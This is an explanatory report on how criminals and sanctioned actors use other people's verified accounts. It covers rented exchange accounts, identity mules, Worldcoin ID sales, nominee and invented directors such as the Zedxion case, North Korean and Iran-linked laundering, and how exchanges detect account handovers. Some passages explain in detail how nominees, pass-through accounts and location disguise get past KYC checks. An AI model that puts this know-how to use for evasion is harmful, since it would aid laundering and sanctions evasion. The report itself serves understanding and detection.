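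Account holders who take a commission can earn far more than those who charge a flat fee. In April 2025 an Australian court jailed a Sydney woman who had rented ten bank accounts to a money laundering syndicate, which moved A$3.8 million through them. At the typical commission of 10%, an average of A$380,000 per account would have earned each account's holder A$38,000, though the Australian Federal Police do not say what the woman received.

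Americans who lent their identities to North Korean remote workers earned very different amounts for similar help. The Record reports that one, a serving soldier, received $51,397, while two others received at least $3,450 and $4,500. The workers earned $1.28 million in salaries under the three names, so the lenders' share was about 5%. Extra duties don't explain the soldier's higher pay, because he and one of the others took drug tests for the workers. The three lent their names for jobs, not exchange accounts, but they too provided something the user could not get without them and kept little of what it earned.

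### Do biometrics stop a willing seller?

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and now called World, in effect tested whether better biometrics could prevent people from selling verified identities. Its device, the orb, scans a person's irises and issues a World ID, a digital certificate that the holder is a unique human being. People who signed up could also receive free cryptocurrency tokens. An iris is much harder to fake than a passport photograph, so if better biometrics could prevent such sales, World IDs should have been hard to sell.

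People were selling Worldcoin identities before the project's token launched. In May 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that buyers in China, where the project was not available, were paying as little as $30 for iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. The company disputed part of this, telling Gizmodo that the buyers were getting verified World IDs, not the scans themselves. Someone had paid people to be scanned by an orb, the project's iris scanner, and the resulting IDs had gone to apps on other people's phones. The orb had worked correctly, since each person it scanned was real and unique.

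The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reports that Worldcoin put sales of World IDs at "a few hundred instances". More than 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so this would be a few in every ten thousand, but the company could count only the sales it had noticed. It changed the in-person sign-up and replaced fixed QR codes with ones that change. It also pointed out that sellers could get their World IDs back by visiting an orb again, which should make buyers wary. The company conceded that these precautions would not fully prevent collusion.

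In August 2024, Singapore's police arrested five people over buying and selling Worldcoin accounts and tokens. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested* (2024), three of them had allegedly recruited people to sign up, then taken over their accounts and tokens in exchange for cash. Officers seized more than 200 mobile phones. By September, seven people were under investigation. The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) quotes a deputy prime minister as saying that Worldcoin was not providing a payment service, but that people who traded its accounts as a business might be providing one. The company told DL News that it had no connection to the suspects and was not under investigation.

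The buyers may have accepted the risk of a second scan because they wanted the tokens. Someone who collects the tokens at once loses little if the seller later reclaims the ID. The risk is more serious for a buyer who wants to keep using an exchange account.

Worldcoin later tried moving the check from sign-up to when the ID is used. Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* describes a feature that compares a new selfie with an image stored on the user's phone when they were scanned. If it works, a buyer will still need the seller after the sale. Maria could still rent out her ID by taking a selfie whenever Leo needed one, though more frequent checks would make this inconvenient and raise her price.

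It is uncertain whether financial firms will use such checks. World launched a set of World ID products for banks in October 2026 and named the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among its design partners. However, *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) notes that World named no bank that had started using the products.

### What the mule keeps, and what it can cost

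After Maria sells her exchange account to Leo, he can change the password and replace her phone number with his own, but he can't change the name on the account or the face the exchange has on file. If the exchange restores access to people who prove their identity again, only Maria can pass that check.

Maria is also responsible for what Leo does, because the account is in her name. If the exchange lets customers trade with borrowed money and Leo loses more than the account holds, it may try to collect the debt from Maria, because its contract is with her. A tax authority may take the trading profits for her income. If police freeze the account, she can't withdraw any of her own money in it. Police seized more than S$200,000 in the Singapore operation against cryptocurrency accounts. The Singapore Police Force warn that people who let others use their accounts will be held responsible for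 transactions linked to crime, so Maria may face prosecution over money she never saw. If she also gave Leo copies of her documents, he can use them to open more accounts.

### Why the mule is a danger to the buyer

Maria is a risk to Leo because she can recover the account. She can tell the exchange that someone has hijacked it, and her documents and face will support the story. Kraken told CoinDesk in 2021 that it either returned such accounts to their rightful owners or disabled them, depending on the situation. Leo loses access either way. If the exchange believes Maria, she may also get whatever he has left in the account.

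Suppose a woman earned $20 for verifying an account that now holds $5,000. If she reclaimed it, she could take 250 times her fee. A commission gives her some reason to wait. But if she keeps 10% of the $2,000 that passes through the account each month, she would need more than two years to earn what she could take today. She could also demand more money for leaving the account alone.

Several things may deter her from taking the account back. She may not know how much it contains, or even who has it after several resales. She would have to lie to the exchange, and an investigation could reveal that she sold the account. The seller probably knows where she lives. Neither she nor Leo would normally report a dispute, so nobody knows how often mules take accounts back.

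A person who has been deceived has less to fear from coming forward. If Maria believed she was working for a real company, she may take the messages and the contract to the police as soon as she discovers the truth. The victim of an impersonation has committed no crime and has good reason to complain. Leo is protected from such a victim only while the victim doesn't know the account exists, and a single letter from the exchange, a tax office or a journalist could reveal it.

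## How do nominee directors get companies onto exchanges?

Leo's last option was to put a company between himself and the exchange and pay Maria to be its director. This takes more work than renting her personal account, because he has to form the company and keep up its filings, but the company's account can do more and may stay open after she leaves.

### What a company account offers

Exchanges generally let companies trade and withdraw more than individuals. A company can also give several employees their own logins, whereas sharing a personal account usually breaks the exchange's terms. Large flows also look less odd in a company account. A student who receives $200,000 a week from forty strangers will attract questions, but a payment firm can explain that it handles payments for customers.

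A personal account also depends on one person's face, whereas a company can replace its director and keep its account. A troublesome nominee is therefore a smaller problem for Leo than a troublesome identity mule, provided he finds a successor who can pass the exchange's checks.

To get these advantages, the company has to submit more paperwork for KYB and explain its business well enough to account for the trading. A search of the official register would have shown that the company behind Resistant AI's account did not exist, but a search helps much less when the company is real and the named owner is not the true one.

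### Disclosed and hidden nominees

Using a nominee is lawful in many countries. A foreign owner may need a director who lives where the company does business, or may want to keep their name off a public register. If Leo tells the exchange about the arrangement, the exchange can verify and screen him as the beneficial owner, and Maria has not hidden anything.

In the hidden version, Maria declares that she acts for herself. Being the director is rarely enough, because the exchange also asks who owns the shares, so she usually has to hold those as well. Drawn as a chain that starts at the account, the arrangement looks like this:

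> Exchange account → company (the customer) → Maria (registered director and shareholder) → Leo (private agreement with Maria)

Following the chain from the left, the exchange can confirm the company from the register, and Maria from the register and her passport. The last link is an agreement that only Maria and Leo have seen, and the exchange doesn't know to ask for it. More companies in the middle would slow the check, but a patient compliance officer would still reach Maria and stop there. To get further, the officer has to notice that Maria can't explain the business, or that someone else supplies its money and instructions.

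### The director nobody could find

The best-documented recent case of a false front involves two exchanges registered in the United Kingdom, Zedcex and Zedxion. On 30 January 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned them together with Babak Morteza Zanjani, an Iranian financier. In *Treasury Further Dismantles Iranian Financier Zanjani’s Network*, which announced more sanctions in July, the Treasury describes them as Zanjani's exchanges and alleges that he used them partly to launder money for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military. Sanctions are an administrative decision and need no trial. Zanjani denies any commercial relationship with the sanctioned companies outside Iran, according to *US Sanctions Family of Iranian Tycoon* (2026) by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists.

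Part of Zanjani's name once appeared on the UK register, where a "Babak Morteza" became Zedxion's director in October 2021. Companies House's *ZEDXION EXCHANGE LTD* lists his successor as Elizabeth Newman, a citizen and resident of the Dominican Republic, appointed on 10 August 2022. Morteza resigned six days later, and Zedcex was formed six days after that. *How Two UK-registered Companies Moved Over a Billion in Stablecoins*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that Zedcex had the same new director and virtual office as Zedxion, and concludes that the two were a single business.

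OCCRP concluded that Newman was fictitious. Iran International's *Fake CEO and cat photos help uncover billion-dollar IRGC crypto network* (2026) reports that its journalists found no passport records, migration history or other sign of such a person. The woman shown as Newman in promotional videos was a model from stock footage. The Jerusalem Post dates one of these videos to March 2022, five months before Newman's appointment.

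DomainTools Investigations' *The Zedxion Corporate Nexus* (2026) instead describes Newman as the person who ran operations from mid-2022, though it also calls her a possible "cutout", meaning a false front for someone else. Its evidence includes a customer-support profile from early 2022, letters to another exchange signed in her name, and a US court summons served at the companies' London address. The profile and letters suggest that somebody worked under the name, but the summons is no evidence that Newman was at the address, which is a virtual office. She was not among the four people the Treasury sanctioned in July 2026, and nobody has publicly identified a real Elizabeth Newman.

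If OCCRP is right, Newman was a synthetic identity and not a nominee, since a nominee is a real person. An invented director was enough because Companies House, the UK registrar, did not verify directors' identities at the time. While Zanjani was director, even screening his full name against the US and EU sanctions lists would have produced no match, because TRM Labs reports that the United States and the EU sanctioned him in 2013 but later lifted the sanctions under the nuclear deal with Iran. A news search would have turned up his 2016 death sentence for embezzlement, which Iran commuted in 2024.

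The filings showed none of the companies' activity. Zedcex repeatedly filed as dormant, meaning it reported no significant transactions during the financial year.

| Year | Zedcex's filing for about the same period | IRGC-linked flows through both exchanges (TRM Labs) | Share of their activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dormant accounts to August 2023 | $23.7 million | 60% |
| 2024 | Dormant accounts to August 2024 | $619.1 million | 87% |
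| 2025 | Confirmation statement with no updates | $410.4 million | 48% |

The two estimates of the total differ enormously, but neither is compatible with dormancy. TRM Labs puts the IRGC's overall share at 56%, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion, though its yearly figures imply rather less. Iran International gives OCCRP's total as roughly $94 billion. The larger number may include trades that never appeared on a blockchain, or trades that never happened, since the platforms advertised billions of dollars a day.

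The exchanges also needed other companies to accept them. TRM Labs found that parts of the operation seemed to run on systems from a Singapore firm that rents out exchange software and wallets, and a Turkish payment company connected Zedxion to ordinary money. Neither TRM Labs nor the Treasury describes what these firms asked about Newman. The case is therefore good evidence of what a company register could hide, but weaker evidence of how a front company passes KYB.

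Companies House acted after the sanctions and OCCRP's report. Global Sanctions' *US-sanctioned crypto firm to be dissolved by UK authorities* (2026) reported in March that Companies House was moving to dissolve Zedxion. The filing history in Companies House's *ZEDCEX EXCHANGE LTD* shows that the registrar removed filings about that company's director and owner on 25 March and published a first strike-off notice on 7 April. The ground for striking it off is that the application to form the company contained misleading, false or deceptive information. The list of officers is now empty, so a compliance officer who looks up Zedcex will find the warning but not Newman's name.

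### Ninety firms at one address

A company needs an address as well as a director, and it can register one where it does no business. Krebs describes an investigation by CTV National News and the Investigative Journalism Foundation into a three-storey building in Vancouver, the registered address of at least 76 currency dealers, eight money services businesses and six cryptocurrency exchanges. The reporters found a massage clinic and a co-working space there, but none of the currency dealers or money services businesses was paying to use the co-working space. Another 97 money services businesses shared an office suite in Ontario.

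These companies had registered with Canada's financial intelligence agency, which might reassure an exchange checking one of them. Ten of the Vancouver firms later lost their registrations, including one whose director had an address in Russia. But a shared address is weak evidence against any particular company, because small, honest firms use registered-office services too. A payment processor in the building served 56 Russian exchanges, but Krebs found no obvious links between those exchanges and the building's other payment companies.

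Those 56 exchanges show another use for a company account. According to Sanders, the analyst who traced their payments, most had kept customers' funds in their own wallets until large exchanges cut off many Russian banks in August 2023. By September they were all operating through the processor, which created a new wallet for every order. Anyone tracing a payment would see only the processor's wallets and would struggle to tell which exchange had handled it, let alone which customer.

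### One corporate client, many customers

An exchange that trades through its own account at a larger exchange is a nested service. Nesting is legal. The host exchange checks the smaller company and treats it as one corporate client, and the smaller company is supposed to check everyone who trades through it. If it doesn't, its customers can trade on the host's market without anyone properly verifying them.

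The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found this pattern at Kyrrex, an exchange registered in St Vincent and the Grenadines. A Dutch model had lost about $1.5 million to a fake investment adviser. Tracing the money led to a wallet at Huobi, a large exchange now called HTX, which refused to say who owned the wallet. Marius Hupkes, the victim's lawyer, obtained a Dutch court order, and in November 2023 HTX disclosed that the owner was Kyrrex. Nearly $10 billion in bitcoin passed through the wallet between February 2022 and July 2025, though most of that may have been ordinary trading.

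Hupkes then needed a second court order to learn which Kyrrex customers had received the money. Kyrrex eventually named 29. One had given an address that combined Geneva and Tirana, and another had listed a French town that does not exist. The second customer had the same name as a beautician in southern France who had once been the victim of a crypto scam, so someone may have stolen her identity. At least 18 customers had supplied little more than a post office box or the name of a town. Kyrrex froze the accounts, but they were already empty. Hupkes believes the holders were money mules.

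Kyrrex rejects the "nested" label, compares itself to a broker and denies any impropriety. It did not use a nominee director. Its co-founder, Mykhailo Romanenko, was the sole director of the St Vincent company and promoted the business in interviews. HTX could have fully verified his identity and still known nothing about the 29 customers, because they used the company's services but did not control it.

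Kyrrex also had a licensed affiliate in Malta, but Malta's regulator said the two were separate businesses with no shared management. ICIJ found that Romanenko was listed as an indirect shareholder of the Maltese company too. He acknowledged that the two companies share many shareholders but said each has its own compliance staff and technology. A host exchange that relied on the Maltese licence would therefore have relied on supervision that did not extend to St Vincent.

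### What the UK register now checks

For a long time, the UK's company register was a poor defence against false owners and directors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Companies House* describes an investigation that identified 168 British shell companies accused of running fraudulent cryptocurrency or currency-trading schemes.

Since 18 November 2025 the UK has been phasing in compulsory identity verification for directors and "people with significant control", the register's term for those who own or control a company. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a person proves their identity once, through a government website or an authorised agent, and receives a personal code that connects them to each of their roles. Acting as a director without verification is unlawful.

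Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements due with their annual confirmation statement by 11 November 2026. Another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. Spotlight on Corruption obtained figures, reported in *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), showing that the registrar sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, equal to almost a fifth of the number of companies on the register. The first prosecutions followed in September, as Young (2026) reports in *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*. The three were fined for failing to verify, which is a different offence from verifying truthfully and then fronting for someone else.

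None of these figures measures how many false directors the check has kept out. It should stop invented directors like Elizabeth Newman and many impostors who use a stranger's details, though a careless authorised agent could let a false identity through. But Maria can still verify her identity, collect her code and falsely declare that she controls the company, and the register will then record that false claim under a genuine identity. The reform probably pushes people like Zanjani from inventing directors to hiring them. Investigators can then question the nominee, who has a reason to ask for more money.

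Finance Uncovered's *The British accountant, his mother and the Uzbek millions* shows how little a register entry can reveal about who controls a company. Reporters found a supposedly dormant British company in Uzbekistan's public procurement records. Phil Brickell, a British MP who chairs a parliamentary group on corruption, said the UK filings appeared to have been "of little to no help" in identifying its real owner.

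### The American reversal

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of companies' beneficial owners, mainly for investigators. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, reports that the requirement took effect in January 2024 and was meant to cover about 32 million companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies required to report.

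The US Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says the exemption relieves millions of law-abiding owners of a burden without compromising national security. The department also plans to delete the information Americans have already submitted. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October to restore the requirement and stop the deletion. The exemption remains in force during the case, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

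The database would not have revealed every hidden owner either, because companies reported their own ownership and a dishonest one could have named Maria. But a false report would itself have been an offence, and it would have given investigators a name to start from. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, though not their American ones.

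Bisanz and colleagues point out that a separate rule still requires some financial institutions to ask who owns a company when it opens an account. The Treasury has to revise that rule too. For now, Maria may have to tell an American bank who owns her company, but if she lies, investigators will have no federal ownership report to compare with her answer.

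## How do fraudsters and sanctioned actors use other people's accounts?

Someone who steals cryptocurrency usually needs a verified account only to turn it into ordinary money, because decentralised exchanges rarely ask for identification.

Launderers also use exchange accounts to break the trail between a crime and its proceeds. Anyone can follow transfers on a blockchain, but an exchange typically pools its customers' deposits and pays withdrawals from its own wallets. An outsider can see money enter and leave the exchange, but only the exchange's internal records connect the two. American prosecutors call an account used mainly for this purpose a "pass-through account."

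People under sanctions, or in a country the exchange excludes, may want to use the exchange for its prices, its payment links and a place to keep a balance. A sanctioned trader needs the same account to keep working for months, whereas a launderer can move stolen money through an account in minutes and use a different one next time.

### North Korea's hackers and their brokers

The US State Department says North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). The fullest official account of what happens to such money is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the team to report on breaches of UN sanctions.

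The team describes a typical laundering sequence of nine steps. In most steps, the hackers use services that rarely require identification, such as decentralised exchanges and mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where each came from. Accounts at centralised exchanges matter most near the end, when the hackers send stablecoins to private brokers who have such accounts, and the brokers pay them in ordinary currency. The team reports that North Korea's agents use "proxy accounts maintained by local facilitators" to get around KYC.

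So the hacker may never log in to an exchange. The exchange verified the broker as its customer, and a professional trader has a plausible reason for large volumes. The broker conceals whom he is trading for. Using him is more like hiring a running point broker than buying a login from a shop.

The brokers can handle very large sums. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the team believes the hackers had cashed out all of it by September. One broker in Hong Kong helped convert more than $100 million of it by April. A broker in Russia converted at least $60 million, only some of it from Bybit. These sums suggest a fairly small number of well-connected brokers, though the team does not count the accounts the brokers used.

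North Korea also uses bank accounts held in other people's names. The team lists Chinese payment cards that are registered to Chinese citizens but controlled by North Korean hackers. The last account these hackers use in someone else's name is often a bank account.

An exchange account is of little use without the other steps in laundering, as one theft shows. In March 2024 a North Korean developer took about $62.5 million from Munchables, a blockchain game. According to Chainalysis, which supplied its analysis to the Munchables team, the thieves cashed out only $6,220 through a deposit address at the exchange MEXC. They struggled to move the rest off the blockchain where they had stolen it, and returned it the next day. *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026) reports that American financial institutions must soon stop dealing with MEXC.

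### Remote workers and borrowed names

North Korea also earned an estimated $350–800 million in 2024 from IT workers who get remote jobs under false identities. In June 2025 American prosecutors asked a court to let them keep more than $7.74 million in seized funds connected with such workers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered* alleges that, to send their pay home, the workers set up accounts "with fictitious identities", moved money in small amounts, switched between cryptocurrencies and mixed their earnings with other funds. Some of the money went through Sim Hyon Sop, who represented a North Korean state bank, and Kim Sang Man, the head of an IT company under the defence ministry.

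Accounts like these probably did not come from willing sellers like Maria. The department does not say in its announcement how many accounts there were or which were at exchanges.

The monitoring team reports that North Korean IT workers buy accounts that someone else has already verified, but most of its examples are at freelance job sites and payment companies. Ukrainian brokers, for instance, sell packages of accounts for an average of $120 to $160. A standard package contains verified accounts at freelance and payment platforms, plus unverified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. This is good evidence that North Koreans buy identities, but much weaker evidence that they buy verified exchange accounts.

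Much of the team's information on this market comes from an unnamed private company. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) finds the evidence on how workers receive and move money "more scattered" than the evidence on how they invent identities and get jobs.

Borrowed accounts can require a lot of work. In Argentina, a collaborator maintained more than 20 accounts at the payment company Payoneer for two North Korean workers. The named holders were mostly Argentines whom the collaborator paid. The collaborator also handled login codes, security questions and identity checks when the workers needed them. Over three years, the collaborator helped pay more than $20 million in cryptocurrency to at least 15 addresses, partly through large exchanges. Some of that money came from sources other than North Korea.

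### A scam network with 144 accounts

In its *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia seeks forfeiture of about $225 million in USDT. Prosecutors allege that scammers befriended people online, persuaded them to invest on fake trading platforms, and laundered the money through 144 accounts at OKX, a large centralised exchange. OKX found the accounts and reported them jointly with Tether, the company that issues USDT.

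All 144 accounts had Vietnamese identity documents on file, but nearly all the logins came from the Philippines. Someone other than the account holder appeared to have taken the verification photographs, apparently in one building, and in several cases two account holders were sitting next to each other. At least two photographs showed a lanyard from a call centre in Manila. Investigators found that 132 of the accounts had used an internet address that at least two others in the group had also used.

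Prosecutors conclude that one group controlled every account. They think the account holders may have worked in a scam compound, a site where workers, often victims of trafficking, defraud people online. If the prosecutors are right, the holders were real people showing their own faces, as Maria did, but some may have had no choice and received nothing.

The accounts took in about $3 billion, or roughly $20 million each, in more than 263,000 deposits. The network passed money from one account to another through outside wallets, and each arrival counted as a new deposit, so the $3 billion total is not the amount stolen. Investigators identified about 434 suspected victims, who had sent around $19 million to addresses the scammers gave them. Some of this money reached 22 of the accounts. The Secret Service contacted 60 of the suspected victims, and all but one described being scammed.

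One victim, the chief executive of a small Kansas bank, had embezzled about $47 million to invest on what turned out to be a fake platform. On 28 June 2023 he sent the scammers about $3.1 million in cryptocurrency. Investigators followed part of it through 17 transfers to one of the OKX accounts, which received eleven deposits worth about $198,000 on 14 August. The scammers had therefore already made the money much harder to trace before they used an exchange account, and the account obscured the trail further.

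Investigators traced money through wallets that mixed many people's funds by assuming that the last money to arrive was the first to leave. This is an accounting convention, and a different one could connect the accounts to different victims or sums. For most of the $3 billion, the evidence consists of signs of common control and the lack of any obvious business reason for so many transfers, each of which cost a fee.

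### Accounts linked to Iran

In 2026 journalists obtained internal documents from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, about money flowing to Iran. *Inside the Binance accounts* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2026) describes two customers whom the company's investigators had examined. From January 2025, an account in the name of a 79-year-old resident of China sent $439 million to an outside wallet. Most of that money then moved to a cluster of wallets that the investigators connected with Iran. An account in the name of a 38-year-old Chinese woman had sent nearly $200 million by a similar route in November and December 2024.

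The investigators concluded that someone had probably used the same device to access both accounts. A company tied to Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong payment firm that did back-office work for Binance, had also shared a device with the accounts. Both accounts had received money from Blessed Trust.

A shared device is good evidence that one person or organisation ran the accounts, but it doesn't show how the operator got them. The man and woman may have sold their accounts, lent them to someone they knew, or been unaware of them. Reporters could not reach either person.

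Binance blocked the man's account in September 2025, about eight months after the transfers began and a month after a law enforcement agency in Seychelles had asked about a terrorism-financing case. It removed both customers in January 2026. In total, Binance customers, including these two, sent the Iran-linked cluster $1.7 billion. About $500 million of that came from a company registered in Hong Kong.

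Binance has not disputed how the investigators connected the money to these accounts, and it declined to discuss the shared device. It says the transfers set off no alerts because no authority had sanctioned the receiving wallets at the time, and that several intermediaries stood between its platform and the sanctioned wallets. Within weeks, Binance fired investigators involved in the initial reports. It denies firing them for raising compliance concerns, and says some left after breaking its data protection and confidentiality rules.

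In February 2026, Richard Blumenthal wrote to Binance for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report that Binance's compliance staff had found 2,000 accounts associated with Iranian entities. In April, another letter from the subcommittee (2026) asked whether Binance had ever declined to act on accounts that seemed to belong to people in Iran, including bought, stolen or shared "drop accounts". Blumenthal did not say how many of the 2,000 accounts might be drop accounts.

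*Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to Bessent and Blanche* (Schiff, 2026) cites a press report that the Justice Department is investigating Iran's use of Binance. It also notes Binance's position that none of its accounts had a direct link to Iran. Binance told Schwartz and Weiss that it was not aware of any investigation.

Babak Zanjani, the financier whom the US Treasury connects to Zedcex and Zedxion, allegedly used Binance too. A Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal compliance reports, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that his network made $850 million in transactions there over two years, mostly through a single trading account. A company director, a romantic partner and Zanjani's sister ran additional accounts, all accessed from the same devices. Binance's investigators treated the pattern as evidence of sanctions evasion. According to Engadget's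 *Iran reportedly funneled billions through Binance to fund its military*, the main account kept operating for up to 15 months even though Binance had flagged the activity, and was still open in January 2026.

Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, called the reporting "fundamentally inaccurate" and said the transactions took place before the people involved were sanctioned, according to The Block's *Binance disputes latest WSJ report on alleged Iran-linked transactions*. The dates are compatible with this, since the reported transactions ran until December 2025 and the Treasury sanctioned Zanjani at the end of January. But Binance also says it bans Iranian users, and that ban would apply whether or not a user was sanctioned.

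Nobody has reported that Zanjani bought an account from a stranger. Someone whose relatives and colleagues are willing to provide accounts doesn't need to buy or rent them. Relatives and colleagues may also be easier to reach if the exchange asks for another selfie, and less likely to steal the balance.

### How long do they need the account?

The cases differ greatly in size and in how long the accounts remained useful.

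| Case | Accounts | Amount | Known period of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam network at OKX | 144, with Vietnamese documents | About $3 billion in deposits, counting some money repeatedly | 98% of transactions within one year | U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia |
| Two Chinese customers at Binance | 2, probably under common control | $439 million and nearly $200 million | Man's account: about eight months before Binance blocked it | Schwartz and Weiss |
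| Zanjani network at Binance | One main account and several others | $850 million | About two years | To Vima |
| Collaborator in Argentina | More than 20 payment accounts | More than $20 million in cryptocurrency, partly from other sources | Three years | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |

Launderers need an account only briefly for each payment. The OKX network averaged about five deposits per account per day, and prosecutors describe pass-through accounts as sending money on promptly. If an exchange closes one of 144 such accounts, the launderer loses whatever is in it that day and sends the next payment through another account. The network still used its accounts for up to a year, since it had no reason to abandon one that worked.

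Trading requires a longer-lasting arrangement because open positions and balances stay in the account. The clearest examples in the monitoring team's report come from currency trading in Japan. In a 2014 case, a suspect had signed contracts with acquaintances that authorized him to trade for them. A North Korean-linked company in China supplied the trading software and could operate the computers in Japan remotely. The profits were about 40 million yen ($286,000).

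In another Japanese case, from 2024, suspects used automated trading software at a securities firm that prohibited it. Police believe that North Korean IT workers wrote the software and that one of them, based in Russia, gave the instructions. The trading earned about 17 million yen ($121,000). About 30% went to the North Korean side, leaving about 70% for the people in Japan. That is far more than the few dollars identity mules receive for a single verification, but the people in Japan were contributing accounts that had to stay open, and perhaps their own money.

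None of these accounts were at cryptocurrency exchanges, and the amounts are tiny compared with those in the laundering cases. But the accounts show that someone abroad can trade for a long time through accounts in other people's names if those people cooperate.

Most of the cases also required people's help, not only their names. Somebody had to gather the OKX account holders and photograph them. The Argentine collaborator was on call for identity checks, and trainers in the Ukrainian trade recommend paying identity owners every month so that they remain available. Such helpers are a weak point. After police in Poland arrested a man who had supported at least 300 North Korean IT workers, workers lost jobs at two or more American companies because they could no longer use the computers he managed. An exchange account that depends on one helper could fail in the same way.

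### The cases nobody sees

All these users are known because somebody noticed them, so they may differ from those who went unnoticed. The OKX network moved billions and left hundreds of victims. Hundreds of millions moved through the two Binance accounts, and a foreign law enforcement agency asked about the case. Someone who rents one account, trades modestly and pays the holder on time gives nobody a reason to investigate.

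Suppose there are 100 large users of borrowed accounts and 10,000 small ones, and investigators find half of the large users but only 1% of the small ones. The known cases will then be 50 large users and 100 small ones, so large users will make up a third of known cases despite being only about 1% of all users.

The selection problem also makes it hard to tell how long borrowed accounts usually last. Lawsuits and newspaper articles rarely cover an account that an exchange closes on its second day, and they don't cover one that nobody detects. The published cases therefore show that some borrowed accounts last for a year or more, but not what proportion do.

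Binance is prominent in the evidence partly because its internal reports reached journalists, and OKX because it reported the accounts itself. Similar activity at an exchange whose records stay private could remain hidden even when the money is traceable. The Block's *Iran-linked exchange sent $676 million to Binance wallets in alleged sanctions-evasion operation* (2026) reports that Reuters traced at least $676 million from Shelbit, an exchange in Dubai, to wallets at Binance. Identifying the holders of the accounts that received the money would normally require Binance's own records.

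## How do exchanges detect sold and rented accounts?

An exchange has to infer that Maria sold Leo her account, because it never sees her give him the login. Some signs exist before the sale, in the sign-up photographs, and others appear only when money moves. Almost every sign has an innocent explanation, so an exchange that acts on all of them will lock out honest customers.

### Faces and documents at sign-up

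An exchange can look for fake documents and faces, and it can look for signs that one person or group is behind several applications.

FATF's *Horizon Scan* on AI and deepfakes describes criminals who collected stolen identity documents and built "hybrid" identities that combined the victims' details with their own. They used these identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. The authorities who reported such cases want firms to use stronger liveness checks, such as ones that combine movement tests with image analysis.

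FATF also warns that methods of detecting deepfakes can quickly become obsolete, which is one reason to be careful with the catch rates that fraud-detection companies advertise. A company can measure its success only on forgeries that it made itself or that somebody later recognised, and it has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate.

Repeated details can expose a group even when every document is genuine, as with the OKX network's verification photographs, which were apparently taken in one building. FATF's *Virtual Assets*, a short list of warning signs for financial firms, includes forged documents and the creation of separate accounts under different names. An exchange that compares each new selfie with earlier ones can find a face that appears under several names.

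An exchange can't detect a repeated face if it appears only once on its own platform and once on each of five others. A forum user quoted by CoinDesk in 2021 told a newcomer that someone could pass several video checks a day. If that person used their own passport at a different exchange each time, every exchange would see one ordinary customer. Maria also looks ordinary because she applied once, as herself.

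### When the account changes hands

Leo's first login may come from a new device in a new place. If he then changes the password and the phone number, the exchange has, within a few minutes, several signs that someone new is using the account. Binance US told CoinDesk that it collected signals when a customer opened an account, at each later login and during each interaction. FATF lists an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile as a warning sign.

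Someone who loses a phone on holiday and buys another leaves much the same evidence as an account sale. An exchange can also miss a real sale, because most of the accounts in CoinDesk's sample came with instructions for disguising the buyer's location. A login from the expected city therefore doesn't prove that the owner is still using the account.

An exchange can detect a handover more easily when the account has a long history. If Maria has used her account for three years, the exchange can compare Leo's habits with a long record of hers. An account opened for sale has almost no such record. Vendors told CoinDesk that they controlled these accounts until they sold them, so any earlier activity reflects the producer's habits rather than the named customer's. But a producer who opens hundreds of accounts may leave similar traces on many of them, which an exchange can look for by comparing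 accounts.

ZeroFox's analyst told CoinDesk that some accounts lie dormant until money moves through them, and asked how an exchange would recognise one that a real person had verified. There is also no handover to detect if Maria keeps the login and carries out Leo's instructions on her own phone, as running point recruits do for launderers.

### How the new user behaves

Once the account is in use, the exchange can compare its activity with what it knows about the customer. FATF's warning signs include withdrawals immediately after deposits, rapid transfers to newly opened accounts, unusually high volumes, and several accounts that seem to act together. None of these proves a sale, since a customer may change their mind and withdraw a deposit an hour later.

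Banks have published more about such monitoring than exchanges have. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system used by OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work. The bank had relied on fixed rules that each checked one thing, such as the number of payments to new recipients. Its new system scores customers on 280 features together, including the ratio of incoming to outgoing money, recent activity compared with the customer's longer history, and links to customers the bank has already reported as suspicious.

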